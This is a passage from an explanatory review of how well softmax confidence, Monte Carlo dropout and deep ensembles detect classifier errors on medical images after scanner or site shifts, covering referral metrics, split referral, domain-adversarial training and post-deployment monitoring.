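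In this benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, a result often summarized as softmax confidence outperforming everything else. However, they count the dropout-averaged probability as one of the softmax baselines. The methods that lost were mostly learned confidence scores and detectors of unfamiliar images. The benchmark left out deep ensembles, so the conclusion does not apply to them.

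Bungert and colleagues took the same approach to medical images. They created acquisition shifts by withholding whole sources from training: a large public chest X-ray collection, one hospital's skin lesion images, or 10 of the 51 experimental batches in a microscopy collection. They also created "manifestation shifts", in which the disease looks different, for example by withholding lung nodules with spiky edges. They also corrupted test images with blur, noise, distortion and brightness changes.

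They trained all their networks with dropout and averaged the results over three runs. The next table shows risk-coverage areas in percent.

| Images | Test | Softmax | Dropout-averaged softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Familiar | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Chest X-ray | Corrupted | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Chest X-ray | Acquisition shift | 23.1 | 22.1 |
| Cell microscopy | Familiar | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Cell microscopy | Corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 |
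| Cell microscopy | Acquisition shift | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| Lung nodules, CT | Familiar | 6.69 | 5.80 |
| Lung nodules, CT | Corrupted | 8.18 | 7.13 |
| Lung nodules, CT | Manifestation shift | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Skin lesions | Familiar | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Skin lesions | Corrupted | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Skin lesions | Acquisition shift | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Skin lesions | Manifestation shift | 49.3 | 49.3 |

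Excluding the skin lesions, dropout lowered the area in eight of nine comparisons, by 2% to 13% of its value. Bungert and colleagues call dropout the best method overall. Its gain is small compared with the harm from the shifts. Moving to another chest X-ray collection raised the area for softmax confidence by 7.8 percentage points, and dropout then lowered it by 1.0. For microscopy, the shift raised the area by 19.1 points and dropout lowered it by 0.6.

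The identical values in the four rows for skin lesions can't show whether dropout helps there. Fifty slightly different networks would be very unlikely to reproduce the original ranking so exactly in four separate tests. The match would be expected if every pass gave the same output, for instance because dropout was inactive when the network processed the test images.

The averages also hide cases where dropout's effect reversed. On chest X-rays, dropout made results worse when the researchers darkened the images and better when they brightened them, at every intensity they tried. A hospital that does not know how its next scanner will differ therefore cannot predict whether dropout will help or hurt.

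Some of the larger gains on familiar images disappeared after a shift. One variant combined dropout with Deep Gamblers, a training method that gives the network an extra output for abstaining. On familiar microscopy images, the combination cut the area from 13.3% to 7.5%. On the withheld batches, the area was 33.2%, slightly worse than the 32.4% for plain softmax.

The researchers judged that no score was reliable enough for clinical use. The extreme case was skin lesions with an unfamiliar appearance, where an area of 49.3% means that about half of the accepted predictions were wrong, on average over all thresholds. The best of the nine scores only reduced the area to 45.5%.

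### Fewer errors or better-ranked errors

Bernhardt and colleagues relied on failure AUROC, while the other two benchmarks relied on the area under the risk-coverage curve. The choice of metric matters most for ensembles, because they usually make fewer errors than a single network.

Suppose a single network classifies 20 retinal photographs and gets four wrong. When the clinic ranks the photographs from highest to lowest confidence, the errors are 12th, 13th, 15th and 18th. An ensemble ranks the photographs in the same order but gets the 13th and 15th right.

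| | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Places of the errors | 12, 13, 15, 18 | 12, 18 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Risk-coverage area | 0.079 | 0.037 |
| Silent errors if the clinic accepts 15 photographs | 3 | 1 |

The two systems tie on failure AUROC because the ensemble's confidence score is no better at separating wrong predictions from right ones. The ensemble's risk-coverage area is less than half as large because it makes fewer errors. A clinic should therefore prefer the ensemble, which would send home fewer misdiagnosed patients. In this comparison, though, disagreement among its networks does not reveal errors that softmax confidence hides.

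Bernhardt and colleagues found roughly this. Their ensembles classified better than single networks on every collection but did not detect their own remaining errors more reliably. Sadib and colleagues reported a lower area under the risk-coverage curve for their thyroid ensemble, but it also classified slightly better, with a diagnostic AUROC of 0.938 against 0.935. The lower area may therefore come entirely from better classification rather than better ranking of errors.

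Dropout can also improve failure AUROC while worsening the risk-coverage area. In one test by Jaeger and colleagues, the transformer classified new subtypes of the CIFAR-100 classes. Dropout raised failure AUROC from 0.818 to 0.832, but accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.7%. The risk-coverage area, where lower is better, rose from 7.0% to 7.6%, so the classifier and failure detector together performed worse with dropout.

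Jaeger and colleagues use a similar reversal to argue for the area under the risk-coverage curve. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet had a higher failure AUROC than dropout (0.889 against 0.875), and earlier work had judged it the best method on that measure. But the dropout network was more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%) and had a lower, and therefore better, area (6.7% against 7.3%).

Improving the classifier can matter far more than changing the confidence score. In a test on unfamiliar subtypes of animals and objects, the convolutional network and the pretrained transformer had almost the same failure AUROC with softmax confidence, 0.780 and 0.782. But the transformer's accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 63.6% for the convolutional network, and the area was 10.5% instead of 17.5%. Adding dropout to the convolutional network lowered the area only to 17.3%.

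### What counts as a fair softmax baseline

Training with dropout changes the weights a network learns, which can make a classifier more accurate even when dropout is off at test time. This can favor Monte Carlo dropout in a comparison if the softmax baseline comes from a network trained without dropout, because any difference then combines the effect of dropout training with the effect of averaging many passes.

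Bernhardt and colleagues object that the plain network in the retinal benchmark by Band, Rudner and colleagues was trained without dropout. Only the variants with dropout met the British screening standard on American photographs in that benchmark. Some of their advantage could have come from training with dropout, which would also have been available to softmax confidence without extra computation at test time. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided this problem by training every network with dropout and switching units off at test time only for the dropout score.

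Jaeger and colleagues instead used the validation data to choose, for each collection, whether to train the softmax baseline with dropout. This compares each method at its best, which suits a clinic that is free to choose any system but is less suitable for isolating the effect of the random passes.

For convolutional networks, the selected softmax baseline was also trained with dropout on Camelyon17, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, so comparing it with Monte Carlo dropout comes close to isolating the effect of the repeated passes at test time. Monte Carlo dropout did better on familiar images in all three datasets and on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, but worse on Camelyon17 tissue from the new hospital.

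The transformer's result on that hospital needs more caution. Dropout had an area of 30.4%, much worse than the 6.3% for softmax confidence, but the two scores came from separately trained networks. The network behind the dropout score was trained with dropout and a learning rate three times as high, and its accuracy on the new hospital's tissue was 60.5%, compared with 83.4% for the other. Much of the gap therefore reflects a worse classifier, and we can't tell from the experiment how much the random passes contributed.

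A fair comparison also depends on numerical precision. With two classes, a logit gap of about 17 makes softmax confidence so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Predictions beyond that point all tie, so they can't be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of the transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Failure AUROC was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit.

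Their benchmark uses 64-bit numbers for this reason. A study that used lower precision could report an advantage over softmax confidence that came from rounding. The loss of 0.09 is larger than most of the differences between dropout and softmax in the three benchmarks, and a clinic can avoid it without retraining a model. The effect was marginal for the convolutional networks, which were less confident.

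### Turning several predictions into one score

An ensemble's result also depends on which score summarizes its predictions. The thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues compared three scores for the same five networks.

| System | Score | Risk-coverage area |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Softmax confidence of the average | 3.10% |
| Single network | Softmax confidence | 3.24% |
| Ensemble of five | Variance of the predictions | 3.62% |
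| Ensemble of five | Mutual information | 4.50% |

The ensemble scored by mutual information was worse at detecting failures than a single network scored by softmax confidence. The study's main referral policy nevertheless used mutual information, because the researchers had decided in advance to test whether disagreement could identify unreliable predictions. At similar referral rates, the mutual information policy suggested no biopsy for 0.39% of the malignant nodules, compared with 0.14% for the softmax confidence policy.

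A likely reason is that mutual information excludes the uncertainty that the networks share, so a nodule ranks as safe when all five networks are equally unsure about it.

Jaeger and colleagues looked for but did not find an advantage for mutual information after a shift, which might be expected because it is supposed to measure what the network does not know. For convolutional networks on tissue from the new hospital, failure AUROC was 0.71 for softmax confidence, 0.70 for the dropout-averaged probability and 0.67 for the mutual information between dropout passes.

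A study of blood vessels in retinal photographs suggests that disagreement works better together with softmax confidence than alone. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, used a network that labels each pixel as vessel or background and can refer individual pixels to a person. The study multiplied the disagreement u by a factor that shrinks as the average probability p moves away from 0.5:

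s = u × (1 − 2|p − 0.5|).

Suppose two pixels both have a disagreement of 0.05, but their average probabilities are 0.52 and 0.92. Their combined scores are 0.048 and 0.008, so the system refers the first to a person much sooner. When the system referred 10% of pixels by the mutual information between dropout passes, the error rate among the remaining pixels fell by 15%. With the combined score, it fell by 39%. Since the added factor depends only on the average probability, the larger drop suggests that this average helped identify errors that disagreement alone missed.

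Scores designed to recognize unfamiliar images can be worse than softmax confidence at detecting failures when the classifier still gets many of those images right. Jaeger and colleagues tested a score that measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class. This distance was the transformer's best score when a classifier of house numbers received photographs of animals and vehicles, all of which it was bound to misclassify. On tissue from the new hospital, where many predictions were still right, the distance had a failure AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for softmax confidence.

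### Ensembles at a new site

None of the three benchmarks provides a broad test of deep ensembles on medical images from new devices. Bernhardt and colleagues included ensembles, but only one of their datasets involved a change of clinical center, and the other two benchmarks had no ensembles. The benchmarks therefore don't provide enough evidence to claim that ensembles are no better than softmax confidence after such a change.

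Some evidence from outside medicine favors both Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. In tests by Postels and colleagues, both clearly beat softmax entropy on corrupted photographs, though all three performed nearly equally in a driving simulation.

Sadib and colleagues tested their thyroid ensemble on a second collection of 614 images, using mutual information for referral and keeping every threshold fixed. Diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79. A policy that had referred 31% of images in the original collection referred 63% in the second, so the ensemble's uncertainty did rise on the new data.

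Even with the additional referrals, 83 of the 227 suggestions that the system made without a radiologist (37%) were wrong, compared with about 5% in the original collection. All 83 were suggestions to biopsy a benign nodule. Malignant nodules were less common in the second collection, which alone would raise the share of biopsy suggestions that were false alarms. But the system also suggested a biopsy for 22% of all benign nodules, about twice the earlier share.

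Without referral, the ensemble was wrong on 33% of the second collection, so the accepted cases had a slightly higher error rate than the whole. This happened because the policy referred almost every image the ensemble classified as benign, and most of those predictions were right. Among images classified as malignant, referral lowered the error rate from 46% to 38%. A stricter policy referred 84% of all images and still left 22 errors among 100 accepted cases. The researchers did not test softmax confidence on this collection, so it is unknown whether it would have done better or worse.

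The results for retinal vessels are more encouraging. Maganti trained a network on 16 photographs from one collection and tested it on two others, one of which showed children's eyes. Dice, a measure of overlap between the predicted and true vessels, fell from 0.79 on the original collection to 0.73 on both new ones. But uncertainty still separated mistakes from correct predictions about as well, with a failure AUROC of 0.85 on the original collection and 0.85 and 0.84 on the new ones.

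Errors may be easier to detect when a network labels pixels than when it grades a whole eye. Most pixel errors lay along the edges of vessels and at their thin tips, where uncertainty is likely to be high with any camera. Whole-eye grading has no such obvious areas of uncertainty. Artificially degrading the images also had a stronger effect than changing the collection. With mild noise and blur, failure AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.65, and referral reduced the error rate by only 8%, compared with 46% before.

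The vessel study doesn't settle whether dropout or an ensemble beats softmax confidence either. Its table lists a failure AUROC of 0.50 for the single network, which is what a score that is the same for every pixel would get, although the network's probabilities could have been used to rank the pixels. The comparison between dropout and the ensemble is also unstable, since dropout with 30 passes had a failure AUROC of 0.72 in one experiment and 0.84 in another, while the ensemble of five had 0.83.

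A faster method detected failures better than both Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble. Maganti ran one network on six flipped and rotated copies of each photograph and measured how much the predictions varied. This gave a failure AUROC of 0.88 and took 0.9 seconds per photograph, compared with 2.7 seconds for dropout and 3.9 for the ensemble.

Large pretrained medical networks might give different results, but there is little evidence on them. Mardhani's experiments with RETFound do not compare softmax confidence with a Bayesian score after the shift. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, the pretrained transformer gained little from dropout on familiar images and did worse with it after every shift that kept the same classes, though some of those comparisons involved differently trained networks.

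The gains should be small if the methods mostly assign high uncertainty to the same images, as Koole and colleagues observed for skin lesions. An ensemble would then refer nearly the same patients as a single network, and differ mainly in how many of the remaining patients it diagnoses correctly. Computing time need not rule out an ensemble, since the thyroid ensemble took about 45 milliseconds per image on an ordinary data-center graphics card.

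Medical benchmarks suggest that Monte Carlo dropout often produces a slightly lower rate of silent errors than softmax confidence, but sometimes a higher one. Ensembles improve diagnosis more reliably, but their ability to detect the remaining errors on images from a new device is largely untested outside retinal screening.

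## Ways to catch errors that the model's own uncertainty misses

Some errors get low uncertainty scores from softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble, so catching them requires information that none of these scores uses. The easiest information to get is a batch of unlabeled images from the new site. Correct diagnoses for some of those images are harder to get but more informative. A second opinion can also help if it comes from a person or model that makes different mistakes.

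### Referring a share of each predicted class

On Indian retinal photographs, referral by entropy removed correctly graded healthy eyes and kept confident false alarms. Srivastava and colleagues corrected this imbalance without retraining the classifier, using a method called split referral:

1. Run the classifier on a batch of unlabeled images from the new site.
2. Separate the images it grades as healthy from those it grades as diseased.
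3. Rank each set by entropy.
4. To refer 30% of patients, refer the most uncertain 30% of each set.

Suppose a classifier grades 1,000 eyes from a new camera as follows.

| Predictions | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Healthy", less confident half | 250 | 40 |
| "Healthy", more confident half | 250 | 5 |
| "Diseased", less confident half | 250 | 70 |
| "Diseased", more confident half | 250 | 30 |

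Suppose also that the camera has pushed all the logits upward, so that every "healthy" prediction is less confident than every "diseased" one. Referring the most uncertain half of all patients then removes every "healthy" prediction, and the error rate rises from 14.5% to 20%. Split referral keeps the more confident half of each set, and the error rate falls to 7%. The 30 most confident false alarms remain, because the method compares them only with other "diseased" predictions.

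Srivastava and colleagues prove that split referral raises accuracy as the referral rate increases, if a higher predicted probability of disease always means a higher actual rate of disease. Under this condition, the most uncertain predictions in each set are the ones most often wrong. Split referral removes the same share of each set, so their proportions stay constant and overall accuracy rises as accuracy in each set does. The proof holds even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. All the models met the condition on the Indian photographs, but a more severe shift could break it, and a clinic needs labels to check it.

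Split referral therefore helps when a new device has shifted the model's outputs toward one class, but it does little about shortcuts. In the earlier example of a hospital where a chest drain no longer indicated disease, referring half of the patients left 27% of the accepted predictions wrong. Split referral would accept exactly the same patients, so the same errors would remain.

### Training the network to ignore the site

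The other successful repair, domain-adversarial training, changes the network itself. It uses labeled images from the old site and unlabeled ones from the new site:

1. Start with a pretrained image network and add two small networks on top of it.
2. Train one of them to grade the labeled American photographs.
3. Train the other to tell American photographs from Indian ones.
4. Adjust the shared layers to make the grading better and the guess about the country worse.

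In the earlier two-feature simulation, a classifier that ignored the feature unrelated to the class would have a 0.6% error rate at both sites. The original classifier did slightly better at the training site but misclassified 29% of class B at the new one.

The table compares referral-curve areas on images from the new sites. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Method | Retinas, AUROC | Retinas, accuracy | X-rays, AUROC | X-rays, balanced accuracy |
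|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary referral | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Split referral | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Srivastava and colleagues describe the gains as typically above 10%. That is true of AUROC on the retinal photographs (11% and 13%) and balanced accuracy on the X-rays (about 12%), but accuracy on the retinal photographs improved by only 3% and 5%, and AUROC on the X-rays by about 5%. The X-ray figures are averages over five conditions. The benefit was clear for consolidation, edema and pleural effusion, where ordinary referral had failed, but no method was clearly best for the other two.

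Several plausible alternatives did not restore a steadily rising curve, including importance weighting, which gives more influence to American photographs that resemble Indian ones. Importance weighting did much better on the Indian photographs with a learning rate one tenth as high, but referral on American photographs then became markedly worse. The researchers had chosen their settings by performance on American data. A clinic without labels from the new site would have to do the same, so it could not have known that the lower rate worked better on the Indian photographs.

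Adversarial training also lowered AUROC at the old site from 0.93 to 0.90. It relies on the signs of disease being separate from the signs of the site. *PANDA* (2026), a paper on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, similarly notes that methods that subtract scanner effects can fail when biology and scanner variation are entangled. In the retinal data, disease was twice as common in India, so visible lesions were a clue to the country. Training could therefore have taught the model to ignore lesions, although the results suggest that it mostly did not.

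The method targets displaced outputs and can remove a shortcut that differs between the two sites, such as a scanner's noise pattern. It doesn't stop the network from using chest drains as a shortcut if they are equally common at both sites. It also deliberately encourages a form of feature collapse by training the network to represent old and new images alike. A distance-aware score calculated from those features would then be unlikely to distinguish images from the new camera from the old ones.

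A simpler fix is to remap the network's outputs without changing the network. Roschewitz and colleagues used this method to correct the Hungarian mammogram scores and found that 250 unlabeled cases from a new scanner were enough. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that the method also responds to a change in how common the disease is. Suppose 10% of patients at the old site score above the decision threshold. After remapping, about 10% of patients at the new site will too, even if 20% of patients there are diseased, so the classifier must miss at least half of the diseased patients. Remapping suits a new scanner in the same population, but it cannot help if the classifier ranks diseased patients below healthy ones.

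### Monitoring a site for change

A model's uncertainty can reveal a change across many patients even when it is of little use for judging a single case. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) describes a test on Mexican COVID-19 data divided into quarterly batches. Researchers trained a network on successive batches and used Monte Carlo dropout to measure its epistemic uncertainty. For each training period, they set a cutoff at the 95th percentile of the uncertainty values and flagged later cases above it for possible human review.

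The flagged cases contained most of the prediction errors. Performance on cases below the uncertainty cutoff was consistently higher and hardly changed as the data aged. This is a good result for dropout, but the remaining errors were not flagged. The data changed over time rather than through a move to a new hospital or device.

A rise in the share of flagged cases can warn of a problem across a whole site. The cutoff is set so that about 5% of cases from the training period exceed it, or 50 in 1,000. If 100 cases in a later batch of 1,000 exceed it, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But this check misses changes that don't affect the uncertainty score. If a new variant of the virus changed the outcome for patients with the same records, their scores would stay the same and the share flagged would not rise.

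A hospital can also monitor the data directly. Fernández-Narro (2025) proposes tracking how clinical data change over time, independently of any model, as an early warning of changes in performance. Such a monitor could detect haze that the classifier's features no longer represent because of feature collapse. It does not identify which patients have wrong predictions, and some of the changes it detects will be harmless.

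*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates tests for covariate shift, changes in how common each label is, and concept shift. Testing for covariate shift requires only images, but testing for concept shift requires labels.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some tools estimate the error rate itself from unlabeled images. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents one called MOVAL. It uses labeled data from the old site to adjust the confidence scores for each predicted class separately until they match the classifier's real performance. It then applies the same adjustment at the new site and takes the average adjusted confidence as its estimate of accuracy.

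The tests used two sets of corrupted everyday photographs, plus skin lesion images from seven institutions outside the training data. The estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Estimates of sensitivity were off by 15.8 points on average, too much for a clinic worried about missed disease to rely on them.

Silent errors are the hardest case for a tool that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, because the model makes these errors with high confidence. In the chest drain example, average confidence is 98.2% at the training hospitals and 97.3% at the new hospital, where half of the predictions are wrong. An estimate based on average confidence would show accuracy falling by about one percentage point, when it actually falls by 48.

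No refinement can remove this weakness entirely. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, no method of estimating accuracy from unlabeled data works in general. Li and colleagues assume that labels mean the same thing at both sites and that the patients are similar. They recommend manual review or more labeling if estimated accuracy falls below the required level, if different confidence scores give conflicting estimates, or if the predicted share of each class changes substantially. For severe shifts, they recommend a small labeled sample from the new site.

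Simulating a new scanner does not replace a sample of real images from it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared simulated scanner changes with real ones in mammography. The simulations predicted the direction of the change in AUROC for 96% of the combinations of model and scanner, but underestimated its size.

### Validating on labeled local cases

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that developers should test referral on patients and in settings like those where the system will be used. The test has to include the referral rule, because the failure on Indian photographs appeared only once referral began.

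A clinic can run the classifier on labeled local cases, apply its usual referral threshold and count the errors among accepted predictions, separately for each device and predicted class. The count includes silent errors from every cause, including concept shift if the labels follow the clinic's own definition of disease.

If the test shows that the classifier still ranks patients well but its scores have shifted, a new decision threshold may be enough, as it largely was for the Hungarian mammograms. If it no longer ranks them well, as happened with Mardhani's classifier on DDR, changing the threshold helps little and the classifier needs retraining or replacement.

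Recalibration can help referral if it is done separately for each predicted class. Suppose local labels show that "diseased" predictions with 97% confidence are right only 85% of the time, while "healthy" predictions with the same confidence are right 97% of the time. After recalibration, a clinic that refers cases below 90% confidence would send those "diseased" predictions to a specialist. For every 100 of them, it would catch 15 errors it would otherwise have missed, but would also refer 85 correct predictions needlessly. A model trained on the same labels to predict errors directly could reduce the needless referrals if some feature distinguishes the errors from the correct predictions.

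Validation describes the site only as it was when the clinic collected the sample. A software update the following month could change the scores again.

### Reviewing confident predictions at random

After the system goes into use, a clinic can keep measuring its silent errors by having a specialist review a random sample of accepted predictions. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be at most 0.05, so

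n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Share of accepted predictions that are wrong | Cases to review |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of cases a specialist must review to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. If the specialist reviews 149 cases and finds no errors, the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero. If the specialist finds three errors in the 149 cases, the best estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 5.8%.

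The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who notices only 80% of errors would need to check 186 cases instead of 149. Hiding the classifier's answer until the reviewer has reached one is also safer, because seeing it could influence the reviewer's judgment.

A clinic can estimate how common silent errors are by reviewing a random sample of accepted predictions, but the review will find few of them. If the clinic accepts 10,000 predictions a year and 2% are wrong, there are 200 silent errors, and a review of 149 cases will find about three. The other 197 or so patients are left with a wrong result unless the clinic uses the findings to change the system, for example by referring every "healthy" prediction from one camera.

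Reviewing only referred cases cannot show how many errors the system makes on the patients it does not refer. Suppose a system refers 200 of 1,000 patients, and specialists find that the classifier was wrong about 60 of them. The other 800 predictions might include 8 errors or 160, and the specialists' records would look the same in both cases. The 200 patients were referred because the classifier's confidence was low, so their error rate cannot reliably be applied to patients for whom its confidence was high. If a new camera makes the classifier more confident in its wrong predictions, specialists may even find fewer errors, because fewer of those predictions are referred.

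An overall sample can also miss a problem confined to one device. If a new camera supplies a tenth of the accepted cases, a sample of 149 will contain about 15 from that camera. Even if 10% of the camera's accepted predictions are wrong, there is about a one in five chance that those 15 include no errors. Sampling each device separately solves this but multiplies the number of cases to check.

Random review is poorly suited to finding missed cases of a rare disease. If 5 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a classifier that called every woman healthy would be wrong only 0.5% of the time, and a random review of several hundred cases might not find any missed cancers. To measure how often the classifier misses cancer, the clinic needs a set of patients whose cancer was confirmed another way, such as by a radiologist's reading or a later diagnosis.

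### Asking an independent judge

A second reader can catch individual silent errors because the reader's judgment does not depend on the classifier's confidence. Having a specialist read every image would remove most of the saving from using the classifier, so an obvious alternative is to use an independently built model as the second reader.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes such a monitor for a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain. The monitor is an ensemble of other models that examines the same scan. Hospitals usually can't access the product's internal calculations, and the monitor doesn't need them. The researchers used the ensemble to sort the product's predictions on 2,919 imaging studies by confidence and to suggest different actions for each level.

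A second classifier is more useful when its mistakes are more independent of the first one's. In the earlier example, each classifier misgrades 10% of retinal photographs, including 90% of a small misleading group. With two possible grades, a second classifier of this kind would disagree with 63% of the first one's errors. One with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes would disagree with 90% of them. The clinic would also have more referrals, because the two classifiers would disagree on 18% of all photographs instead of 13%.

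A judge is less likely to share the model's mistakes if it has different training data, a different developer or a different kind of information. A judge trained on data where drains and collapsed lungs rarely occur together is less likely to rely on the drain to detect a collapsed lung. One that uses test results instead of images cannot learn a scanner's noise pattern. *PANDA* applies a related idea in training by aligning brain scans with information that does not depend on the scanner, such as cognitive test scores. This substantially reduced false alarms on scans from weaker magnets.

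An independent judge can therefore catch errors caused by shortcuts or feature collapse, as well as errors shared by all members of an ensemble. It will miss cases that mislead both the judge and the model, such as when both learned an outdated definition of disease and so give the same wrong answer.

### When the recipient does no better

Referral reduces errors only if the specialist is more accurate than the classifier on the referred cases. If the classifier would be right on 70 of 100 referred cases and the specialist is right on 90, referral prevents a net 20 errors. If haze in the images hides the lesions from both, and each is right on half of the cases, referral gives no net reduction in errors. A confidence score that identifies difficult cases may therefore select exactly those on which the specialist does no better than the classifier.

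Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measured this with simulated robots. A robot policy is a network that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position into movements. The researchers trained one policy on demonstrations of ten household tasks, and a "supervisor" policy on the same demonstrations with altered inputs mixed in, such as reworded instructions or a blank image from the wrist camera. They ran both policies three times from each starting position, with normal inputs and with 12 alterations of the kinds the supervisor had been trained on.

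| Condition | Original policy | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 79% | 79% |
| Average over altered inputs | 58% | 71% |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 13% | 58% |
| Object names replaced by synonyms | 27% | 68% |

Handing a task with normal inputs to the supervisor did not improve results on average. When something hid most of the target object from the main camera, handing over caused extra failures because the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy. Moving the camera lowered both policies' performance about equally.

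Keller and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores could identify the cases worth handing over. Two of the scores, like the distance-aware methods described earlier, measure how far the policy's internal features are from those of its training demonstrations. A third measures disagreement between two separately trained policies. For each task, the researchers rated the order of referral on a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 matches the best order in hindsight.

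| Score | Referral, 0 to 1 | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, features near the action output | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Distance, image and language features | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.40 | 0.75 |

All three were clearly useful, but each captured less than half of the possible gain. One reason is that unfamiliar inputs are not always harmful. For example, mild image noise raised the uncertainty for the wrist camera without reducing success.

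In a separate experiment without altered inputs, the best score reached only 0.11, although the supervisor succeeded far more often than the original policy. Much of the variation came from chance, since the same policy could both succeed and fail from the same starting position. The scores were much better at choosing between tasks, but counting the training demonstrations for each task worked about as well.

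Results at a new site would probably be worse than those with altered inputs, because the supervisor had trained on the same kinds of alteration. The study also did not send referred cases to people. A specialist who has never seen images from a new scanner may have a smaller advantage over the classifier than on familiar images. And if the photograph is misleading, as with a malignant skin lesion that looks benign, the patient needs another kind of test, such as a biopsy.
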